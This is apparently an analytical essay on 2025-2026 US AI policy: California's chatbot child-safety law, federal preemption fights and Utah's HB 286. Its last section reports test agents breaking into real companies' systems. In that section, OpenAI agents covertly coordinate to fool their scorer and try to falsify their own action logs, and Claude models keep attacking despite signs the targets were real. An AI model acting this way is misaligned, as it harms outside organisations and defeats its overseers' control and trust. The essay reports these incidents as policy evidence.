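The Assembly's privacy committee later cited the March letter when it explained that critics had attacked the measure and the sponsors had put it on hold. But the February opposition is a more likely cause of the hold, because Encode and Fairplay had welcomed the decision five weeks before the letter. The opposition may not have been the only cause, since Common Sense Media had said from the start that it would accept quick action by the legislature instead.

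The dispute divided child-safety groups, with Common Sense Media on one side and Fairplay, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Children Now on the other. Encode, which had spent part of 2024 on a bill about catastrophic harm from frontier AI, joined the critics, as did EPIC, which works on present harms. They agreed that OpenAI should not draft the law that would govern it, and this did not require a shared view of extinction risk.

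AI ethics researchers make a similar argument about the industry as a whole. In the AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*, Amba Kak, the institute's co-director, argues that companies can no longer oppose every rule because the public fears AI, so they try to steer the rules instead. Kak was not discussing the California measure, but the description fits OpenAI's conduct there well. The company fought AB 1064, then proposed a measure that changed little, then offered its support for a stronger one that protected it from lawsuits by families.

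Steyer's position is easier to defend than the critics allowed. A campaign against a company with OpenAI's money might have ended in another defeat, and the merged measure included audits and risk assessments that Common Sense Media had failed to get through the legislature in 2025. The measure's weakness was that a poor compromise in it would have been much harder to fix than one in an ordinary bill, which the legislature can amend the next year by a simple majority.

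### SB 1119 and its twin

Padilla introduced SB 1119 on 17 February, five days after the statement from Encode and Fairplay, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks carried an identical bill, AB 2023, in the Assembly. The Assembly's privacy committee described both as attempts to build on the ballot measure's framework. The bills kept the risk assessments, audits and parental controls, but covered more kinds of harm and let families sue.

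Both bills also tried to stop chatbots from giving a child replies so "sycophantic" that they were likely to undermine the child's ability to make decisions. They defined a sycophantic reply as one that validates a user's preferences with the main purpose or effect of keeping the user engaged. Lawmakers took the decision-making test from California's privacy law, which applies it to "dark patterns", interfaces that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make.

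The committee cited an experiment by Stanford computer scientists to show why flattery needed a rule. The scientists found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. After a single flattering conversation, participants were less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel, and more convinced that they were right. They also trusted the flattering systems more and wanted to use them again, so a company that made its chatbot more honest might lose users.

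In 2025 the industry mocked AB 1064's rule against putting validation above accuracy by asking what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old about Santa. The new definition mostly avoids that problem, since a kind answer about Santa is unlikely to overwhelm a child's judgement. But it creates another, because a court would have to decide whether a reply served mainly to keep a child talking. The American Innovators Network called the rule too vague to follow and a possible breach of the First Amendment.

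To answer the constitutional objection, committee staff drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in a 2024 Supreme Court case that speech protection may weaken as a machine's output becomes less connected to a human choice. The staff thought the state could restrict a chatbot's replies because no one at the company selects the words. Supporters of the bill, however, called flattery a deliberate design choice. The two arguments are compatible only if courts distinguish between choosing how a product behaves and choosing what it says. The judge in the Setzer case had moved toward that distinction by letting the family's claims proceed as product defect claims.

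### Encode and the Children's Advocacy Institute in April

Encode supported SB 1119 when the Senate's privacy committee heard it on 20 April. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a legal centre at the University of San Diego, opposed it, as did TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the American Innovators Network. The institute had also signed the February letter against the ballot measure.

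The institute and industry groups objected to the bill's definition of psychological harm for opposite reasons. The bill counted such harm only if it was severe, was reasonably foreseeable, and would affect "a reasonable child". Industry groups argued that children differ too much for a company to know what would severely harm a hypothetical one. The institute, quoted in the Senate committee's analysis, thought the law should not wait for harm to become severe. It also wanted a clear ban on emotional manipulation that repeatedly draws children back to a chatbot.

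Its third objection was unexpected for a children's group. The institute warned that "the AI cheating" was the greatest threat to any risk assessment, and that the bill had to deal with it. This presumably refers to models that behave better under test than in ordinary use. AI safety researchers have long worried about such behavior because it could hide a dangerous capability or goal. The institute had reached the same worry by asking whether anyone could trust a company's tests of its chatbot.

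The committee did not record Encode's reasons for supporting the bill. Most likely, Encode supported it because it lacked what Encode had opposed in the ballot measure. Elected lawmakers had written the bill, families could sue, and the legislature could amend it later. Encode also seems to have treated the bill as something to improve, since by July it was among the supporters asking for stronger provisions. The institute preferred to wait for the changes before giving its support. Encode was therefore more accommodating than the institute in April, although in February it had opposed working from OpenAI's text just as firmly.

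By the July hearing the institute had moved to "support if amended". It cited a New York bill that built on AB 1064, and it asked California to ban chatbots from simulating intimacy, affection or friendship with children. Common Sense Media had joined the supporters by then, which put it back in a campaign with groups that had attacked its deal with OpenAI. Neither committee's list included the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, ControlAI or DAIR.

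### What changed before the bill passed

Lawmakers amended SB 1119 again on 28 April, 25 June, 17 August and 28 August. By the end of June, the bill set civil penalties of up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, per child. It also limited children by default to one hour per conversation and two hours a day. TechNet objected that these limits would apply to general assistants as well as companion chatbots, so a 17-year-old might run out of time while doing schoolwork. It added that nobody could yet know whether SB 243 worked, because companies had not begun reporting under it.

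The California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, which Padilla's office published when the bill passed on 31 August, gives the clearest account of the final text. By then the bill's authors called it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. The table compares the final text with the ballot measure and the bill's June version.

| Provision | Ballot measure, January 2026 | SB 1119, late June | Adam's Law as passed |
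|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | State's age signal or the company's own system | State's age signal | State's age signal |
| Risk assessments | Annual | Annual | Before release of a new or substantially changed chatbot |
| Independent audits | Reported to the attorney general | Annual, reported to the attorney general | Reported to the attorney general |
| Warnings to parents | If the system determines that a child "will" suffer severe harm, with exceptions | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm, if accounts are linked | If there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or the company knows that the child has self-harmed |
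| Romance and manipulation | Ban on simulating romance or creating emotional dependence | Limit on flattery, but no general ban on simulated romance | Reasonable measures against romantic role-play, excessive flattery, and manipulation that encourages reliance or isolation |
| Family lawsuits | None under the measure | For any violation that causes actual harm | For violations involving crisis referrals, warnings to parents, default settings or harmful output |

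The late amendments gave something to each side. The institute and its allies got rules on romantic role-play and emotional manipulation that the June version lacked. The industry got limits on families' right to sue, as the listed grounds no longer include a missing risk assessment or audit. Warnings to parents now concern self-harm instead of every serious risk to the child.

The final law still gives parents considerable control. Notifications are off by default, time spent using chatbots is limited, and chatbots can remember only a limited amount from past conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. The law also restricts targeted advertising in chats, protects children's data and creates an incident-reporting system overseen by the attorney general.

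Adam's Law is softer than AB 1064 in one important respect. The vetoed bill was based on what a chatbot could foreseeably do, whereas the new law makes a company liable if it fails to take reasonable measures against harmful output. A company whose chatbot still produces harmful output after reasonable precautions may have a defence that AB 1064 would have denied it. Under Adam's Law, a company also does not have to prove its chatbot safe before teenagers can use it, which helps explain why Newsom could sign it after vetoing AB 1064.

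The new timing of risk assessments suits people who worry about frontier AI because companies must look for dangers before they release a model, as Weiss had proposed. However, the assessments cover only dangers to children.

### OpenAI's support and the signing

OpenAI endorsed the final bill, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, along with 12 other bills on children's safety online (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Matthew and Maria Raine, Adam's parents, called the bill a serious and much needed step forward.

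Lecher adds that Newsom had signed two other bills earlier that week that set standards for independent auditors of AI tools. In July, the Assembly's privacy committee had suggested that SB 1119 use the same auditing rules as those bills. A year after lawmakers dropped audits from both 2025 bills, California had audits for children's chatbots and was building a profession of auditors who could inspect other AI systems.

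Common Sense Media can reasonably claim that its deal with OpenAI helped produce the law. The legislature used the ballot measure as a starting point, and it would have been awkward for OpenAI to fight audits and risk assessments in August after publicly accepting them in January. The critics can claim credit for the private right of action and the wider definition of harm, neither of which OpenAI had agreed to when it backed the ballot measure. OpenAI ended up endorsing a law that lets families sue it, so advocates could get more than the company had agreed to in January.

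## Attempts to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Congress can override California's chatbot laws, like any other state AI law. In 2025 and 2026, the White House and Republican leaders in Congress repeatedly attempted preemption, which is the use of a federal law or order to stop US states from making or enforcing their own rules. No single victim or scandal prompted these attempts, but they alarmed both ethics advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates because a few lines in a federal bill could have disabled all the state AI laws they supported at once.

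Congress has never passed a general law on AI, so most of the rules come from the states. Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* describes state laws as the only enforceable safeguards against discrimination, deception and catastrophic misuse, a slight overstatement because the federal Take It Down Act covers some deepfakes. Ethics advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates both had a lot to lose if state laws were overridden. Colorado's AI Act deals with discrimination by automated systems, an old concern of AI ethics researchers, and California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. State of AI named both laws as possible first targets when the federal government prepared to sue states over their AI laws.

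How much authority a state loses depends on the kind of preemption. A moratorium blocks state rules without putting a federal standard in their place. A federal ceiling replaces state rules with a national standard that no state may exceed, while a federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further. Even a floor overrides some state laws. *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that a state law is preempted if nobody can obey both it and the federal law, or if it obstructs Congress's goals. A child-safety group could therefore oppose a moratorium but accept a floor, or even a strict enough ceiling.

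### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. States could still have passed such laws, but they could not have enforced them for ten years, and the bill created no federal rules to take their place.

On 21 May, 77 organisations led by Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance asked congressional leaders to reject the provision. In extracts published by Common Sense Media (2025), they argued that AI companies would get "no rules, no accountability, and total control". They warned that the provision would stop states from acting on "hyper-sexualized AI companions" and social media algorithms, and from protecting whistleblowers. Companion chatbots had become a national issue seven months earlier, when Megan Garcia sued over her son's death. Whistleblower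 protection matters especially to people worried about frontier AI, because a laboratory's staff may be the first to learn that a model is dangerous. But the signatories wrote mainly about children, and none of the leaders quoted in the announcement mentioned extinction.

Campaigners also had good reason to doubt that Congress would quickly replace any state laws it overrode, because it had been slow to act on deepfakes. James Steyer of Common Sense Media pointed out that Congress had passed only one AI safety law, presumably the Take It Down Act, which Trump had signed two days before. That law had overwhelming support, yet it was signed 19 months after girls at Westfield High School reported fake nude images of themselves.

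In *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (2026), an opinion article for the conservative Daily Signal, Joel Thayer attributes the House's support for the moratorium to fear that a growing patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in a race with China. The patchwork was a real problem, and many people who want strict rules would also prefer one national standard to fifty state ones. But that is a reason to pass a national standard, and the moratorium would have removed the state rules without creating one. Adam Billen of Encode argued that technology companies knew they could stall laws in Congress and wanted to stop the states from acting as well. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance said a ban on state laws would give the industry all the leverage it needed to block a federal law.

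In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had long campaigned for online child safety, negotiated a shorter and narrower moratorium. She abandoned the deal a day later, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *A view from DC*. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, which by then would have lasted five years, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws* (2025). The margin overstates how many senators opposed preemption in principle. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, voted to remove the moratorium but continued to promote preemption.

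People who rarely agree opposed preemption. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* lists child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. In *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI*, the AI Now Institute, whose researchers work on AI ethics, also urged legislators to speak out. Many of these people acted separately and signed no joint statement. The letter of 77 organisations is better evidence of a coalition, although Encode was the only one of its four leaders that also worked on frontier AI. The signatories only had to agree that states should keep their powers, even if they disagreed about how states should use them.

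### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. In November Trump urged Congress to add a federal AI standard to it or to pass one separately. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted preemption in the final text, although neither chamber's version included it. MacKenzie complained on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, that nobody had published the wording or even an outline.

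This time the leaders considered offering rules to protect children online in return for preemption, according to a Politico report cited in Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025). The House Energy and Commerce Committee had meanwhile scheduled a hearing on 19 child-safety bills, including a version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). The Senate version of KOSA would require platforms to take reasonable steps to stop features such as endless scrolling from harming minors. The House had removed this requirement, known as a duty of care, from its version.

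Child-safety advocates were suspicious. An opinion article in the Daily Signal said many in Congress believed Republican leaders were offering the bills to get these advocates to stop opposing preemption. The article called for separate bills on the two subjects and cited a poll by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, and YouGov, in which voters opposed putting preemption in the defence bill by three to one. ParentsSOS, a coalition of 20 families who had lost children to online harms, promised to "vocally oppose the package" if it contained a weakened KOSA that overrode good state laws, according to *House energy commerce kids online safety package hearing*.

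Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports that on 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but said that he and his colleagues were still looking at others. Transformer concluded that preemption without a meaningful federal substitute was finished in Congress. It took Nathan Leamer's endorsement of a federal framework as a sign that the industry knew this, because the framework would have seemed far too strict six months earlier. Leamer runs a group financed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

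The White House turned to an executive order it had first considered in November, as Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) had predicted. Trump signed it on 11 December. A president cannot cancel a state law, so the order directed the Justice Department to form an AI Litigation Task Force and challenge state AI laws in federal court.

The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a national AI law that would preempt state rules, except those on child safety. The exception applied only to the proposal and did not rule out task force lawsuits against child-safety laws. Even so, it was a shrewd concession, because child-safety advocates had done much to defeat the moratorium. If their own laws were safe, they had less reason to defend Colorado's rules on discrimination or California's on frontier AI.

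Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI. Thayer counts hundreds of online child-safety bills in 27 states in the first half of 2026.

### Utah's HB 286

In January 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, introduced HB 286, the AI Transparency Act, which combined child protection with frontier safety. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only the largest models reach. The bill placed its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

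Each of these large developers would have had to publish a plan for handling safety risks. Those with a chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access would also have had to publish a child protection plan. Developers would have had 15 days to report safety incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

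Encode and the Secure AI Project, a group that promotes state rules for frontier AI, were the main backers of the Utah bill. Parents testified that chatbots had groomed and psychologically damaged their children, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt flew to Salt Lake City to support the bill. The Secure AI Project hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican speaker of the Utah House, to lobby for it. The group also commissioned a poll that found 91% support among Republicans, though this figure comes from an interested party and probably reflects the popularity of child safety more than opinions about computing thresholds.

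On 12 February the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", which ruled out the obvious compromise of keeping the child protection plan and dropping the rest. The bill had cleared a House committee with no votes against it, but it failed in the Senate. Child protection had won over Republican legislators who might have ignored a bill about frontier AI, but the frontier rules gave the White House a reason to oppose a bill that also protected children.

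Fiefia's defiance did not visibly hurt his career. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though voters may have had many reasons besides AI. He and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states in all, also signed a letter opposing a proposed three-year federal freeze on state AI laws. They warned that "the tech industry will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

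Congress could easily override one half of HB 286 and leave the other in place. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill with the same computing threshold as HB 286, would have stopped states from imposing transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers but kept state rules that protect minors. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep laws more protective than the bill.

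### The charge of using children as cover

The fight in Utah revived a suspicion that had followed the deepfake campaign of 2024. The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket* accuses groups linked to effective altruism of using children to get frontier AI regulation passed in Republican states. The Dossier is a fiercely partisan newsletter, and the article treats its opponents' motives as proven, but it also gives specific facts. Encode gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign five days before he introduced HB 286. Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism. Encode presented opposition to the bill as an attack on children.

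The donation shows that Encode supported Fiefia, but it doesn't show that Encode bought the bill. Fiefia had already written a 2025 law requiring social media services to let users move their data to a rival. The Dossier traces Encode's funding through the Future of Life Institute to a network of donors around Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, but gives no amount for either step.

The text of HB 286 supports the charge more than the funding does. The bill would have required child protection plans only from large frontier developers. That would have included OpenAI, but Character.AI, the service Sewell Setzer used, would probably have been too small. California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots based on what they do, regardless of the company's size. HB 286 looks more like SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, with a child protection plan added. Someone who only wanted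 to protect children from chatbots would be unlikely to start with a law like SB 53.

People worried about catastrophe have also publicly recommended something close to this tactic. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* advised them in 2025 to talk about nearer harms, and ControlAI said it hoped that rules on deepfakes would leave protections in place against later threats. These statements are better evidence than The Dossier's because they come from people who favour the approach, and they show that it was never much of a secret.

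The Dossier quotes no reply from Encode or the Secure AI Project, but Encode's record partly rebuts the charge. Encode had lobbied against sexual deepfakes since 2024 and supported AB 1064, California's vetoed chatbot bill, after that bill had lost its general testing system, so its interest in children clearly predates its work in Utah. The frontier rules in HB 286 were also in plain view, in a bill called the AI Transparency Act. The backers did lead with the most popular part of their bill, as campaigners usually do. It is fair to criticize that emphasis, but it does not show that they deceived anyone about what the bill would do.

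Supporters of preemption faced a similar charge, and in their case a participant in the talks more or less confirmed it. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project attended a White House meeting on child safety in June 2026. Politico's *White House's new push to block state AI laws* (2026) quotes him as saying officials understood that "a robust kid safety package is how you get to preemption".

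### Religious and conservative family groups

Schweppe's organisation and several other conservative groups formed a joint campaign on AI, the Alliance for a Better Future. It launched in late March 2026 and expected to spend at least eight figures that year, partly on targeted advertising (Macias, 2026, *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech*). Its launch video showed parents telling Congress how chatbots had harmed their children. Brad Littlejohn of the think tank American Compass chairs the alliance's policy council, whose other members come from the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies, the Family Policy Alliance, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the American Principles Project.

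Some of these groups joined out of religious conviction. In *Family Policy Alliance Announces Partnership to Protect Kids*, DeRoche (2026) told supporters that AI was exposing adolescents to material on self-harm, suicide and "gender confusion", and promised to engage the issue "in a God-fearing, pro-family way". Many AI ethics researchers would reject that description of gender and consider restrictions based on it harmful. They could still agree with these groups that a company should be held responsible if its chatbot encourages a child to die by suicide.

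Neither announcement mentions human extinction or loss of control, so these groups' entry into the debate did not by itself bring the two sides closer together. Some had worked with Encode before, including the American Principles Project, which had supported its letter on deepfakes in December 2024. Their main contribution was political influence. A Republican White House can dismiss criticism from Public Citizen much more easily than from the Heritage Foundation, and it needed conservative family groups for its next attempt at preemption.

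### The offer to trade child safety for preemption

On 8 June 2026 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was negotiating with Blackburn, the senator who had withdrawn her support for the moratorium a year earlier. The White House would support child-safety and deepfake legislation in exchange for preemption of some state AI laws. The proposed package contained the Senate version of KOSA, age verification, and the NO FAKES Act, which would let people sue over unauthorised AI replicas of themselves.

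Blackburn had begun with a much larger draft in March. Roll Call (2026) reported that it would have required chatbot developers to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent foreseeable harm to users and, two years after becoming law, would have ended online platforms' legal immunity for what users post. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, Blackburn named a co-founder of ParentsSOS and the music and film industries among the draft's supporters. She also had personal reasons to want a deal. She was running for governor of Tennessee, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that Trump had not yet chosen between her and another Republican candidate.

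On the day of the report, White House officials met the American Principles Project, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the Ethics and Public Policy Center, and RAINN, which works against sexual violence. Victims or conservative families might trust these four groups, none of which was a catastrophic-risk group. The officials met separately with technology companies, including Apple, Meta, Google and xAI.

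The dispute was mainly about how many state laws the package would override. Blackburn's office said the package would stop states from legislating only on the subjects it covered. Citing people familiar with the meeting, Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell (2026) reported a broader proposal in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*. It would have overridden state rules on age verification and parental consent for social media, as well as state versions of the GUARD Act, a federal bill to protect minors from chatbots. But the White House's core package did not include the GUARD Act, so states could have lost their chatbot laws without a federal replacement. Six months earlier, the executive order had directed officials to spare child-safety laws. A White House official said the administration had taken no position on the proposals.

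The groups at the meeting did not reject the idea outright. Schweppe told Politico that they had asked the White House to add the GUARD Act or another regulation of children's chatbots, and to replace any state laws it overrode with strong federal rules on the same subjects. Another conservative advocate feared that a trade would "block some future action that we need on the state level". Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told Mitchell that preemption must never reach further than the federal protections in the same bill, and that his group would oppose the broad version some White House officials wanted.

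| Organisation | Position on the trade |
|---|---|
| American Principles Project | Open to it if the package regulated chatbots and put strong federal rules in place of state ones |
| National Center on Sexual Exploitation, Ethics and Public Policy Center, RAINN | Attended the White House meeting, which ended without an agreement |
| Institute for Family Studies | Would oppose preemption that went beyond the package's own protections |
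| ParentsSOS | Had promised in 2025 to oppose a weakened KOSA that overrode good state laws |
| James Madison Institute | Wanted the administration to walk away |

Cochrane's test is sensible for a child-safety group because the group can judge a bargain by comparing two lists of rules. It is less useful to people outside the bargain. A package could pass by overriding only child-safety laws, which would leave state rules on discrimination and frontier AI in place. But the test gives a child-safety group no reason to object if Congress later trades those other rules for weak federal ones. Thayer calls preemption a bargain in which broader preemption requires broader federal protections, and his version of the test has the same limitation.

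Reports that Meta had stopped opposing the package made some advocates more suspicious. The company's reasons were apparently the package's preemption clause and another bill, the App Store Accountability Act, which would shift some responsibility for children from Meta to Apple and Google. One advocate who had worked on KOSA told Mitchell that if Meta could accept the bill, it was probably not the one the advocate wanted. A mother who had lost a child to suicide called it "devastating" that the White House had not consulted bereaved parents.

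Free-market groups disliked the trade for the opposite reason. The James Madison Institute thought the administration would accept too much regulation in exchange for preempting state laws on only a few subjects, and expected it to have to accept even more if child-safety groups also got the GUARD Act. In *TPA to Congress* (2026), about a House package of child-safety bills, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance complained that "the language of child protection" made heavy regulation harder to oppose.

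### Child safety without preemption

The House then weakened the case for a trade by passing child-safety rules without overriding state AI laws. On 29 June it voted 267 to 117 for the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which combined 14 earlier proposals, including the House version of KOSA and rules on chatbots. The March version of the bill set a national standard that states could not exceed, according to Children and Screens (2026), a research organisation. By June, after talks with Democrats, the standard had become a minimum that states could exceed. The bill also left out the preemption of state AI laws that Silicon Valley wanted, Politico noted.

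Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reports Senator Maria Cantwell's objection that the package, even with the new wording, would have prevented landmark lawsuits over the design of social media. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, replied that states could still pass stronger laws. The Congressional Research Service supports Pallone's reading. The bill overrides state laws only where they conflict with it, and expressly preserves product liability claims and state laws that give minors greater protection. Judges would still have to decide what counts as a conflict, but the bill is far narrower than a moratorium.

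Many senators objected more to the missing duty of care. Without it, platforms would only need reasonable policies on a list of harms, and a company might meet that requirement on paper without changing its product. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who sponsors KOSA with Blackburn, also wanted no preemption, "period". The White House therefore had to satisfy a House that had dropped the duty of care and a Senate that wanted it back, while its own officials disagreed about how far preemption should go. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* also reports that child-safety groups were uncomfortable with overriding state laws at all. Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin separately filed the DEFIANCE Act, on sexual deepfakes, as an amendment to the next defence bill.

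In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA, according to *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the committee advanced four proposals that day, some of them dealing with chatbots. After Blackburn released her March draft, Cochrane had told the Daily Signal that KOSA and the GUARD Act might pass both chambers if Congress separated them from the rest, and the committee's vote partly supported his view. But in October Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track KOSA, as Charles (2026) reported with evident approval in *Rand Paul Blocks Bipartisan Senate Push to Fast-Track Federal Online Censorship Legislation*.

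Despite Blackburn's talks, Congress had passed neither KOSA nor a law preempting state AI rules by early December 2026. The child-safety groups' conditions had made the trade harder, but they were not the only reason it failed. Democrats distrusted it, the two chambers disagreed about KOSA, and time was short in an election year. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) described a weak measure on electricity costs as the only AI legislation Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms.

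*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September Cruz was negotiating with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would address catastrophic risks from frontier AI and also override state AI laws. Catastrophic-risk advocates now had to decide, as child-safety groups had in June, whether federal protection for their own cause was worth the loss of state laws that mattered to others.

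## The AI agent break-ins of summer 2026

By the end of summer 2026, when Senator Cruz was negotiating his frontier AI bill, AI agents had broken into the computer systems of several companies. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks with little human direction. These agents were taking cybersecurity tests, and their developers had not meant them to attack anyone outside the tests. Catastrophic-risk advocates had warned for years that AI might escape its developers' control. In September, consumer and child-safety groups signed on to the same warning.

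### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an intruder had got into its systems. It did not yet know who was responsible. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its own agents had broken in during a test in which it had intentionally left safeguards off. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

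OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had received impossible tasks, because the software they were supposed to break into had no usable flaw. They worked together to fool the program that would score them. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

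About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that they were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored, although early reports said they wanted to steal the answers. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined anyway. They also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and had small successes in about 7% of the transcripts. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, writes in a summary (2026) that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and that their main target was the automatic scorer.

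OpenAI chose the dates and questions the investigation covered, which excluded its safeguards and the later intrusion into its own infrastructure. It could also remove confidential details from the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models, and it left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR's investigators acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outside scrutiny, and that this affected some drafting decisions. They stand by their conclusions and had about 1,300 transcripts to support them. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it is not enough to establish how careless OpenAI was.

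### Anthropic's verdict on its own models

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and on 30 July reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth, from January. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.

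Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept referring to the internet as simulated. In September it withdrew that account and admitted it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence to justify continuing, and had acted recklessly, pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task.

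Anthropic's judgement of its own product deserves some suspicion, though its second account was harsher than its first. Anthropic also reported that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

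Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers deliberately gave it access. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

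### The letter of 16 September

By mid-September the incidents had drawn the Senate's attention. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. But senators disagreed about what to pass, and President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

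The next day 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's two party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Secure AI Project and FAR.AI, an AI safety research group. Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Tech Oversight Project, the democracy group Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed, as did Encode. One of the individuals was Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded.

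The signatories wrote that the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts should have made one thing clear: advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They made three demands:

- The government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators should have to examine models before companies use them internally as well as before release.
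- Federal law should set a floor and leave states free to add stricter rules.

They called these the minimum for a federal law and said that whistleblower protection and further rules on children's chatbots also deserved attention.

Cruz's negotiations had raised the question of whether catastrophic-risk advocates would give up state laws in exchange for federal rules on frontier AI. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety wanted such rules more than anything else, but both demanded a federal floor and told the Senate not to trade away state laws. The Institute for Family Studies also took a firmer line than in June, when its Daniel Cochrane had been open to limited preemption. In the letter, the institute asked Congress to let states go beyond any federal rules.

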